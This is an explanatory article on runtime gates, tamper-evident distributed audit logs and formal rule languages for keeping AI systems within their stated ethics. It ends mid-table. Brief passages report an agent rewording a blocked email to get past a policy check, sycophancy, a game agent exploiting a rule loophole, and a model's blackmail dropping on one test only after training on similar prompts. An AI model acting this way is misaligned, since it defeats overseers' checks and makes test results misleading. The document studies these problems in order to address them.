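# Runtime rule enforcement and distributed audit logs as means of ethical compliance in deployed AI systems

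## What are runtime enforcement and distributed audit logs?

Runtime enforcement and distributed audit logs are two technical ways to hold an AI system to the ethical commitments of the organisation that deploys it. Runtime enforcement checks the system's actions while it runs and intervenes before an action breaks a rule. A distributed audit log is a record of those actions that several parties hold or verify, so the organisation running the system cannot rewrite it unnoticed.

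Organisations publish ethical principles for their AI systems, but the systems do not always follow them. Runtime enforcement and distributed audit logs both address this problem. They apply to robots, systems that decide on loans or benefits, and language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

### A lending assistant and its five rules

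Consider an imaginary bank that uses an AI assistant for small loans. The assistant takes in an application, requests a credit record, approves or refuses the loan and writes to the applicant. A model trained on past loans produces the decision, and a language model drafts the letter. On its website the bank promises its customers privacy, fairness, respect, clear reasons and human control over large sums. To give those promises some force, it adopts five rules for the assistant:

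1. Send applicant data only to approved addresses.
2. Approve no more than 50,000 euros a day without human sign-off.
3. Follow every refusal with an explanation.
4. Give the same decision to two applications that differ only in ethnicity.
5. Send no misleading or degrading letter.

The promises on the website are the bank's *stated ethics*, meaning the principles, commitments or behaviour specifications that an organisation publishes for its AI system. A *rule* is a requirement precise enough that a program can test whether an action or record satisfies it. The bank's five rules vary in how fully anyone can check them. For example, a program can easily check an address against a list, but it can't use a list to decide whether a letter is degrading.

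### Where the gate and the log sit

A *trace* is the sequence of actions that a system takes in one run. For the lending assistant, a short trace might be receiving an application, requesting a credit record, refusing the loan, and sending a letter. The designer decides how finely to divide the sequence. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), an analysis of what monitoring can achieve, allows steps as small as a single memory access and as large as a call to a whole procedure. If the trace records only that the assistant sent a letter, and not the letter's text, nobody can use it to check the wording.

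A *gate* is the component that inspects a proposed action and allows it, blocks it, replaces it or refers it to a person. It sits between the assistant and the channel that would carry out the action, such as the mail server or the payment system. If the assistant proposes to email an applicant's file to an address outside the bank, the gate checks the address, finds that it is not on the approved list and blocks the email before it reaches the mail server.

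Unlike a monitor that only reports problems, a gate intervenes. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) makes this distinction for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. The robot's gate, called an enforcer, observes its execution and modifies its behaviour to keep it within a set of ethical rules. The enforcer wraps around the robot's control software, which engineers can develop separately. A gate has to cover every route, because if the lending assistant can reach the mail server without going through it, the rule on approved addresses won't be enforced for emails sent that way.

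The *log* records the trace but does not block any action. A useful entry would include what the assistant proposed, what the gate did with the proposal, which version of the model was running and who signed off. The log becomes valuable later, when a person or body (the *auditor*) uses it as evidence to establish whether the system complied with its rules and who was responsible if it did not.

An ordinary log is weak evidence against the organisation that keeps it, because that organisation can edit it. A *tamper-evident log* lets others detect if someone later alters or deletes an entry. In a *distributed log*, several parties hold copies or signed summaries, so no single party can rewrite the record unnoticed. In the bank's case, these parties could include a regulator or a consumer association. An independent party that stores and countersigns such summaries is called a *witness*.

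In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Auditability is the property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence to do so, and auditing is the process of doing so. To show why these matter, they describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company must then find out what happened, whether the agent broke policy, and who or what was responsible.

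A gate alone is not enough to answer those questions. In a variant of the same example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent tries again with different wording, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the check blocked nothing or the agent retried and got around it. The log should therefore record the gate's refusals as well as the actions it allowed.

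### Preventing violations or sanctioning them

In the 2000s, researchers on multi-agent systems worked through a choice similar to the one between a gate and a log. In a multi-agent system, many programs with different owners trade or negotiate with one another. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, studied electronic institutions, the platforms that set norms for such programs. These institutions cannot access their participants' internal states or rewrite their goals, so they have to uphold their norms from outside.

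One way to do this is *regimentation*, which makes the violation impossible. For example, an online shop does not ship goods until the buyer has agreed to pay by card, and a chess program does not let a player move a rook like a bishop. The alternative is to leave the violation possible and sanction it, which requires additional norms. Grossi and colleagues give an example based on organ allocation in Spain. The substantive norm forbids using racial data to allocate organs. A check norm requires an inspecting authority to carry out random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires a fine for a hospital that breaks the ban.

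Grossi and colleagues use "enforcement" for checking and sanctioning after the fact. "Runtime enforcement" means intervening before the violation occurs, which is nearly the opposite. A gate that blocks an action regiments a rule, while a log supports the detection of violations and the sanctions that follow.

Most real institutions punish some violations and prevent others. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a small program that simulates a train station. If a passenger stands on the platform without a ticket, the program records a violation and imposes a fine of 10 euros. If a passenger would be on the train without a ticket, the program attaches a special violation marker to that state, and the programming language blocks any action that would lead to it.

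One reason not to regiment everything is that doing so can make a service slow and inconvenient. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose couriers wait while each recipient opens the parcel and confirms that nothing is broken. Nobody would ever accept a damaged parcel, but deliveries would be slow and recipients would always have to be at home. A bank that sent every letter to an employee for approval would face much the same problem.

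Their other reason is that violations can be useful. A chess player might make an illegal move to signal something, and a reputation for honest play means little where cheating is impossible. This reason applies less to the bank, which gains nothing from an assistant that is free to leak data. A related concern about flexibility applies more, because full regimentation requires the designer to know all permissible actions in advance, and loan applicants have circumstances that nobody foresaw.

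Sanctions work only if someone observes the violation and the target responds to punishment. A railway, for example, can fine only the travellers it catches without a ticket. Grossi and colleagues point out that simple software agents have no concept of a sanction, so punishing one mainly gives its developer an incentive to redesign it. Likewise, a fine can affect the lending assistant's credit model only through the bank that trains and runs it.

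A deeper difficulty is that checks and sanctions are duties too, and someone can neglect them. Grossi and colleagues put this in a formula. Let *S* be a set of norms, Regiment(*S*) the norms in it that the institution makes impossible to violate, and Enforce(*X*) the set *X* together with the norms for checking and sanctioning violations of *X*. Then:

Implement(*S*) = Enforce(*S* \ Regiment(*S*))

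The backslash means "without". If the bank's gate regiments the rules on approved addresses and the daily limit, three rules remain, and the bank has to add duties to check them and to respond to breaches. Those duties are also norms, so the formula applies again to the enlarged set. At a chess tournament, for example, the referee may miss an illegal move, so a committee has the power to annul the game, but the committee may also fail. An institution stops adding duties only when it regiments the last set or leaves violations of it unaddressed.

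Grossi and colleagues thought one level of checking was enough for electronic institutions, because the designer of the institution also programs its referees and can therefore assume that they do their job. They acknowledged that this assumption depended on the state of the field and might not last. It fits the bank poorly, because the bank builds the gate, keeps the log and would pay the fine. An outsider has little reason to take the bank's records on trust, which is the case for having other parties hold part of the evidence.

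### Why a learning system needs outside checks

With conventional software, an inspector can also read the code and check whether it contains, for example, an instruction to request human sign-off once the day's approvals reach 50,000 euros. Schneider notes that compilers and theorem provers analyse a program's text to deduce information about all its possible executions.

A learning system contains no such instruction. Training adjusts a large number of numerical parameters, and these determine how the lending assistant decides. An inspector who reads the surrounding code learns how the bank loads the model and where it sends the output, but not which applicants the model will refuse. Nian and colleagues note more generally that one can inspect an agent's code and configuration before deployment, but not the behaviour it will produce.

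That behaviour can also change while the code stays the same. When the bank retrains its credit model on this year's loans, or replaces the language model with a newer one, decisions and letters may change. Any earlier tests were run on a system that is no longer in use.

Gates and logs avoid part of this difficulty because they work on actions, whatever process produced them. The check on approved addresses is the same before and after retraining. De Sanctis and colleagues keep their rules in a separate model, so engineers can add or remove a rule without rebuilding the robot's control software. If log entries include the model version, an auditor who sees refusals rise sharply in March can check whether a new model went into service that month.

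### A short history

The gate comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be malicious. It recommended building on the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised uses. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, was too large to qualify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Schneider later gave a general account of execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. One of his example policies forbids sending a message after reading a file, and its monitor has to remember only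 whether the program has read a file. Secure logs developed alongside this work. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considered an attacker who captures the machine that keeps the log. Its method protects only the entries logged before the capture. The attacker cannot read these entries, and cannot change or destroy them undetected.

Gates for norms of conduct came next. AMELI, a software platform for electronic institutions, paired each participating agent with a "governor" that let only permitted actions through. Around 2009, roboticists used the same word for the "ethical governor" of a military robot, which stood between the robot's controller and its actuators and tested each proposed use of lethal force against encoded laws of war and rules of engagement. It suppressed the action if any prohibition applied, or if no rule of engagement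 required the use of force. The design relied on a strong assumption that the robot's sensors could tell combatants from civilians accurately enough. More recently, developers have placed gates on the tool calls of language-model agents, the requests through which a model deletes a file, sends a message or issues a payment. Nian and colleagues used a gate that checked each call before it ran and recorded the result in a tamper-evident log, and they measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

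## How far do AI systems depart from the ethics stated for them?

An organisation can fall short of its stated ethics in three ways. Its engineers may not build what its principles call for, the company may not do what it promised the public or a government, and the model it releases may not behave as its published specification describes. At the imaginary bank, the credit team might never work out what "fairness" requires of its model, the board might promise an annual bias review and never commission one, or an assistant might send a degrading letter. Researchers have studied these gaps with different methods, so their figures measure different things.

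### Between principles and engineering practice

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019) observed in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that they had converged on principles much like those of medical ethics, under which doctors should respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. He argued that the resemblance was misleading because medical principles rely on support that AI development lacks.

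Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. A developer of the bank's credit model therefore has no equivalent of a patient. The applicant wants a loan, the bank wants few defaults, and no professional duty determines whose interests come first.

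Medicine also drew specific rules from a long history of failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in US research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees and licensing boards apply the resulting standards to difficult cases and can sanction doctors who ignore them. Software engineers have historically worked without a licence that could be revoked, and Mittelstadt found the codes of their main professional associations short and theoretical.

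Mittelstadt accepted that hospitals have budgets too, but argued that strict regulation stops them from putting their finances before patients. He also accepted that medical standards had not prevented all negligence. His argument is therefore a comparison between medicine and AI development, and it would be weaker if the law gave AI developers similar duties toward the people their systems affect.

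His other concern was vagueness. People can agree on "fairness" while meaning incompatible things by it, and the disagreement appears only when someone has to write a requirement. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) thought it a mistake to blame the principles for this, just as it would be a mistake to blame a country's constitution for being of no direct use in regulating medical appliances. They were more critical of the tools meant to put principles into practice, such as checklists and software for detecting bias.

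Morley and colleagues concluded that almost all of these tools are either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool lets developers pick whichever reading of a principle suits them. If the bank may choose among several measures of fairness, for instance, it can choose one that its model already passes. A strict tool imposes a single reading where society has not agreed on one. Morley and colleagues also complained that developers often treat such a tool as a one-off test, when a system needs evaluating throughout its operation. This need for continued evaluation is a reason to check systems at runtime.

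Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, offered five explanations for the gap:

- AI affects people in more ways than engineers usually consider.
- Responsibility falls between many hands.
- Engineers and social scientists frame the problems differently.
- Developers face more tools than they can assess. One review had counted 106.
- Organisational processes and norms get in the way.

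The bank illustrates the problem of many hands. Engineers answer for the model's accuracy, managers for revenue, and an outside ethics adviser may have no real say over either, so nobody has the job of preventing degrading letters. Some critics regard published principles as a way to deflect scrutiny. Schiff and colleagues thought this true of some organisations but preferred a more charitable account, in which a company consists of groups with competing aims. On that account, a company's practice can depart from its principles without anyone intending to deceive.

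Even a detailed code of ethics may not change what developers decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted online. About half read that their fictional employer had built its culture on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the employer had strong ethical standards. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

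This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a code with a general reminder. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 34 students without the code chose to copy data to a personal drive and work on it at home, and none of the 29 with the code did.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. None of the 19 said they would write software to evade a test, and students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to (p = 0.013). This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control who knew the story, but it fits Mittelstadt's account of medicine, where well-known failures shaped later conduct.

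Practice has changed since 2018. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Practitioners had become more aware of ethical issues, work on them had become more routine, and companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. But training was still limited, organisational support was uneven, and few tools suited practitioners' daily work. Most of this evidence is self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so it remains largely unknown which measures change what engineers build.

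### Between company commitments and company conduct

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labeling AI-generated images and audio.

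Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and searched for material that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point on an indicator if the material showed it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

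The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple came last at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats.

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Apple had also signed less than six months before the cut-off.

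The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, at 92%, partly because half the companies made no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not define what protecting children required.

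The 53% is best read as the share of promised steps for which companies had published adequate evidence, not the share they carried out. This limit reflects a gap in the commitments themselves, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what would count as fulfilment and require companies to publish evidence, for example in a report six months after signing.

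### Between a published specification and a model's outputs

Some developers publish a *model spec*, a document that describes how they intend their models to behave. Chan wrote in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly done so at the time. If a developer has published no spec, outsiders cannot measure how far its models depart from the behavior it intended.

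In a well-known example from April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users, which was contrary to the company's own spec. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals in training.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested for such departures systematically, using 118 statements from three documents: OpenAI's spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models, and Google DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, a dialogue system from 2022. A language model wrote prompts to test each statement. For example, one OpenAI statement requires "rational optimism", and a prompt to test it might come from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. In this case GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement.

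The researchers kept 20 prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all, and collected answers from 16 models. Other language models judged whether each answer complied. The main measure used a company's own model to judge its models' answers against its own document. This was deliberately generous to developers, whose models should at least meet that standard. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 would be full compliance. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results.

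These scores do not measure how often ordinary users encounter violations. The researchers chose prompts to draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so difficult cases may be more common in the test than in everyday use. Google's score calls for particular caution because Chan notes that it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to the company's models.

OpenAI published its own test in March 2026 in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test has 596 prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance, and covers 225 clauses of the spec. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the compliant answer is one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

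GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, on 87%. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement over GPT-4o to changes in the spec since OpenAI trained the older models. They also warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test gives trivial and vital clauses the same weight. The prompts were simple, text-only and free of tricks, so the test did not cover models that act through tools, such as a lending assistant with access to a mail server.

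Both tests use language models as judges, which makes it possible to grade thousands of answers but adds another source of error. For example, Ahmed and colleagues found that most models scored poorly on an OpenAI statement about preventing imminent harm. Under that statement, the assistant should disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. When a prompt described an emergency, models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues faulted the judges for applying the statement literally instead of according to its purpose, and also faulted the statement's wording. A gate that relied on the same judges and statement would have blocked instructions that could save a life.

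Grading errors can also change a comparison between companies. When OpenAI tested how well Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Claude matched OpenAI's o3 in one scenario only after the testers allowed for the automated grader's mistakes. In OpenAI's 2026 test, the model that scored highest was also the grader, and it may have favoured its own reading of the spec. Guo and Wolfe had people label sample answers to check the grading notes, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

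A high score may also reflect training on the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training a model on prompts very similar to a test for blackmail. The model blackmailed much less often on that test but did no better on a separate alignment assessment that Anthropic kept out of training. A developer that trains on published spec prompts could likewise raise a model's score without making the model follow the spec more closely elsewhere.

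### When the standard itself changes

An organisation can also narrow the gap by changing the document that outsiders measure it against. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the spec as an evolving document with a process for changing it. There are good reasons to revise it, and the sentence that led judges to penalise CPR instructions, for example, needs rewriting. But a revision can also raise a model's compliance without changing its behaviour. Chan warns that a developer could respond to public criticism by changing its spec and leaving the model alone. He adds that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to make difficult requirements vaguer or omit them.

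Anthropic has replaced the constitution that Ahmed and colleagues tested with *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which contrasts setting clear rules with cultivating good judgement. In *Claude’s new constitution*, the company accepts that rules make a model's actions more predictable and testable, but it reserves absolute prohibitions for a few especially dangerous behaviours. Elsewhere it prefers judgement, because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation nobody foresaw. This approach may well produce better behaviour, but it also leaves outsiders with fewer statements they can test mechanically.

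The White House commitments changed as well. In July 2023 they covered models more powerful than any then available. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so it included a company's next model even if that model would still trail the industry leaders. Anyone judging compliance therefore needs to know which version applied at the time, and a log should record the versions of both the rules and the model.

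### What a gate can reach

A runtime gate is best suited to the gap between a specification and a model's outputs. Tests such as SpecEval estimate how often a model departs from its specification, whereas a gate can stop an individual departure. The gate can enforce the rule on approved addresses by checking a list, but it needs a judge to assess "rational optimism", and the judge's mistakes will lead the gate to make errors.

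A gate cannot close the gap between principles and engineering practice, because it needs a rule before it can check anything. Someone at the bank must first decide what fairness requires and take responsibility for that decision, although installing a gate may at least force the bank to address the question.

Runtime enforcement does little to close the gap between companies' commitments and their conduct. A gate could block an AI-generated image that lacks a label, but most of what the companies promised the White House was work for their staff, such as sharing information about risks or giving safety teams real authority. If a company neglects that work, its model takes no action for a gate to block. A log can help with a few of these promises. For example, a record of everyone who has opened the model weights, with copies held outside the company, would let an auditor check whether access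 was as restricted as the company had promised.

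## How is an ethical principle turned into a rule a machine can check?

Before a gate can enforce a principle such as respect for autonomy, someone has to work out when the principle applies, what the system can sense in that situation and what it should then do. They can write the answers as *SLEEC rules*, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Under a SLEEC rule, if something happens, then the system must respond in a certain way, unless an exception applies, in which case it must do something else.

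### From principle to rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through how to turn principles into checkable rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The designers first list what the robot can sense and do, because its rules can refer only to these capabilities. This robot can detect a person lying on the floor, receive a signal from a smoke alarm, check by voice whether the person agrees to something, and call emergency support.

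Next, lawyers, ethicists, developers and users choose the principles that matter, including autonomy. No sensor detects autonomy, so the group uses assent as a *proxy*, something the robot can observe that stands in for the principle. Under the resulting rule, if a person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, it must not call during those four minutes.

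The proxy is imperfect because an unconscious person cannot assent. If the robot treats silence as a lack of assent, the rule delays help for someone who urgently needs it. The designers would have to write the rule so that it distinguishes a refusal from no answer, and the robot would have to be able to detect the difference.

Working on the rules can therefore lead designers to change the robot. A robot cannot fulfil a duty of care if it has no way to call anyone, and adding a camera creates a need for privacy rules. Calinescu and colleagues think designers should stop the project if they cannot find a workable combination of capabilities and rules.

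### An exercise rule with three exceptions

The rehabilitation robot that De Sanctis and colleagues designed for diabetes patients has a more complicated rule for training sessions:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how to continue,
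- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case tell the patient that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

The default and the first exception serve the patient's health by promoting exercise. The second exception puts the patient's wishes ahead of the exercise programme, and the third puts avoiding harm ahead of the programme. The order of the exceptions therefore ranks the principles for this situation.

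Later exceptions take priority, but in the formal version an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. This produces four cases:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask how to continue |
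| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

A patient who completes every repetition but hurts a knee will therefore see the next exercise a minute later, while one who stops early because of pain will first get encouragement. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not suspend a session when a patient only lacked motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main control software. This may be reasonable, but a nurse who read the rule in English would probably expect an alert in both cases.

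The nurse's reading is closer to the one Calinescu and colleagues use. In their version of the language, the last exception whose condition is true decides the response, whether or not the earlier conditions are true. The same English sentence can therefore become two different programs.

The difference matters only for some rules. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but still opens them if the user is highly distressed. Distress matters here only when the robot would otherwise refuse, so both readings give the same result.

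### When two rules conflict

Sensible rules can still conflict. The home robot also has a rule to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the person falls, refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth.

Software can find such conflicts before deployment. Calinescu and colleagues describe one tool that compares rules in pairs and another that examines the whole set. The second can also detect rules that are too weak to prevent a known harm or so strict that the robot cannot do its job.

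The software does not decide how to resolve the conflict. One solution from Calinescu and colleagues is to shorten the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves time to report a fire. However, a refusal would then prevent the robot from calling for only one minute even when there is no fire. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the fall rule would preserve the longer ban.

### SLEEC@run.time

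De Sanctis and colleagues later enforced such rules on a running system, an approach they call SLEEC@run.time. They wrote nine rules for the rehabilitation robot, including rules on privacy during training, requests for medical data, and when to wake a patient for a meal.

Four academic experts reviewed the rules in successive interviews, and the team revised them along the way. One expert suggested a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. Two experts thought a rule against sharing a patient's data without consent protected autonomy, but another saw it as a legal requirement, and the team adopted that view. All four had published on SLEEC methods and worked in fields related to computer science, so their approval is limited evidence that the rules would suit patients or nurses.

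The enforcement software runs in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use. For example, it reports a room at 26 °C or above as "too warm".
2. An enforcer passes these conditions to a formal model of the rules, which returns any obligations that now apply.
3. An executor translates each obligation, such as alerting the nurse, into tasks.
4. The robot's own control software carries out those tasks ahead of anything else it had planned.

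Staff can upload a new version of the rules while the robot is working.

To test the software, the team generated 750 combinations of conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. The software gave the expected response every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, and evaluating the rules accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of the average. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which would matter only for sets much larger than those in use.

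The perfect score shows that the software applied the rules as the team had formalised them. It does not show that the rules were right, since the expected responses came from the same reading of "unless". It also does not show that a robot can recognise a patient in pain, because the team supplied the conditions artificially, using a small wheeled robot as a stand-in, to keep perception errors out of the test.

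De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which responded correctly. That prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute rest. They acknowledge that their nine rules may miss ethically relevant situations, in which the enforcer would have no rule to apply.

### What deontic logic adds

SLEEC rules state what a system must do when something happens. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, can express some norms that do not fit this form. In its notation, O(*p*) means "*p* is obligatory". O(not *p*) means that *p* is forbidden, and *p* is weakly permitted if no such prohibition applies.

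A stronger kind of permission explicitly lifts a prohibition. Suppose several of the bank's rules forbid sending applicant data abroad, but the bank may send it when an applicant who has moved asks. A plain "if, then" rule would require the assistant to send the data. A SLEEC exception can switch off the rule it belongs to, but the designer would have to add the exception to every rule that contains the ban. In deontic logic, one permission can lift all the ordinary prohibitions on an action without requiring anyone to perform it.

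Duties can also conflict. SLEEC ranks the exceptions within a rule, so a designer has to rewrite rules that conflict with each other. *Defeasible* deontic logic, in which further information can overturn a conclusion, lets the designer rank the rules themselves, so the higher-ranked rule applies when two require incompatible actions.

Finally, some duties arise only once another has been broken. For example, the bank's assistant must not send data to an unapproved address, but if it does, the bank must tell the applicant. If a designer writes the first duty as the statement "the assistant never sends data to an unapproved address", a record of such a leak contradicts it, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Deontic logic avoids this by separating what ought to happen from what does. An ordinary conditional such as "if data leaks, notify the applicant" does not, on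 its own, record that the leak was a violation.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, built a gate, called a normative supervisor, that uses defeasible deontic logic. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", the character can eat the ghosts for extra points. A program that had learned the game by trial and error often ate them. The researchers then imposed the rule "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts".

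The program has no "eat" action and can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. The supervisor therefore needs *constitutive norms*, which state that one thing counts as another in a given context. Moving north, for instance, counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and close enough to enter the same square. Since nobody knows where the ghost will go next, the supervisor forbids any move that might result in eating it.

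At each step the supervisor receives the positions and the available moves, and a theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid. The trained program then chooses the best of the others. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil by giving each one a score:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

It offers the program the move or moves with the highest score. All rules count equally toward the score, so a designer who thought some violations worse than others would need to add weights.

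Over 1,000 games, the program ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it. It won about 91% of games either way. The supervisor recorded the violations it could not avoid, and in almost all of them Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts.

Those records also helped find gaps in the rules. In another version, only the blue ghost was forbidden, yet Pac-Man ate it once in 100 test games. The researchers found that Pac-Man could reach a power pellet and the ghost at the same moment, and the game made the ghost edible only after Pac-Man had committed to the move. Pac-Man could therefore eat the ghost that the rule was meant to protect without breaking the rule as written.

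A broader ban can close such a gap but also keep the system from doing its task. When the researchers banned Pac-Man from whole regions around the power pellets, it ate no ghosts but also won no games, because those regions contained ordinary pellets it had to eat to win.

A rule that relaxes after a violation can encourage violations. In one test of permissions, eating a ghost gave Pac-Man permission to eat more. Over 1,000 games, it broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the simple ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points led the learning program into more situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

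To test a duty that applies when another rule is broken, they added a rule that if Pac-Man ate a ghost, it had to do so while standing still. They applied this rule to a recorded situation in which every available action broke the ban on eating ghosts. The supervisor now recommended only stopping, because moving would have broken both rules.

The supervisor checks one move at a time, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from a trap several moves ahead. Later work moved some of the ethical reasoning into training. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) used penalties for violations to handle exceptions and duties that arise when a rule is broken.

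### Words with open texture

"Ghost" and "eat" have exact meanings in Pac-Man, but legal and moral terms rarely do, and "degrading" in the bank's rule about letters does not. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *open texture* in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that more careful drafting could not remove the problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in the ones they did not foresee.

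The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt criticizes "legal by design", her term for building a legal requirement into a system so that it cannot be broken. People can argue in court about what a law means for their case, but code fixes one interpretation in advance and applies it automatically, which can leave them no chance to do so. She prefers "legal protection by design", which builds in safeguards, including ways to contest a decision.

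A defender of formal rules can answer that Hart also thought most rules have a core of clear cases. A gate can enforce the core and refer doubtful cases to a person. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes a simple version in which the system acts on its output if a measure of uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise sends the case for human review or falls back on a safe default.

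This answers only part of the objection. A model can assign high confidence to a case that its designers never imagined, so the gate may not flag the case as doubtful. People therefore also need a way to challenge decisions that the gate let through. Basir includes such a mechanism, which partly addresses Hildebrandt's concern.

### Fairness measures that cannot hold together

Other terms have several exact definitions that conflict. Basir turns fairness into a limit on differences in error rates between groups. In the bank's case, the relevant error might be refusing an applicant who would have repaid. If *r* is the share of such applicants whom the bank refuses in each group, the rule is:

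|*r*(A) − *r*(B)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the bank will accept. The rule is precise, but it may be incompatible with other reasonable requirements. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and that more people in group A would default:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
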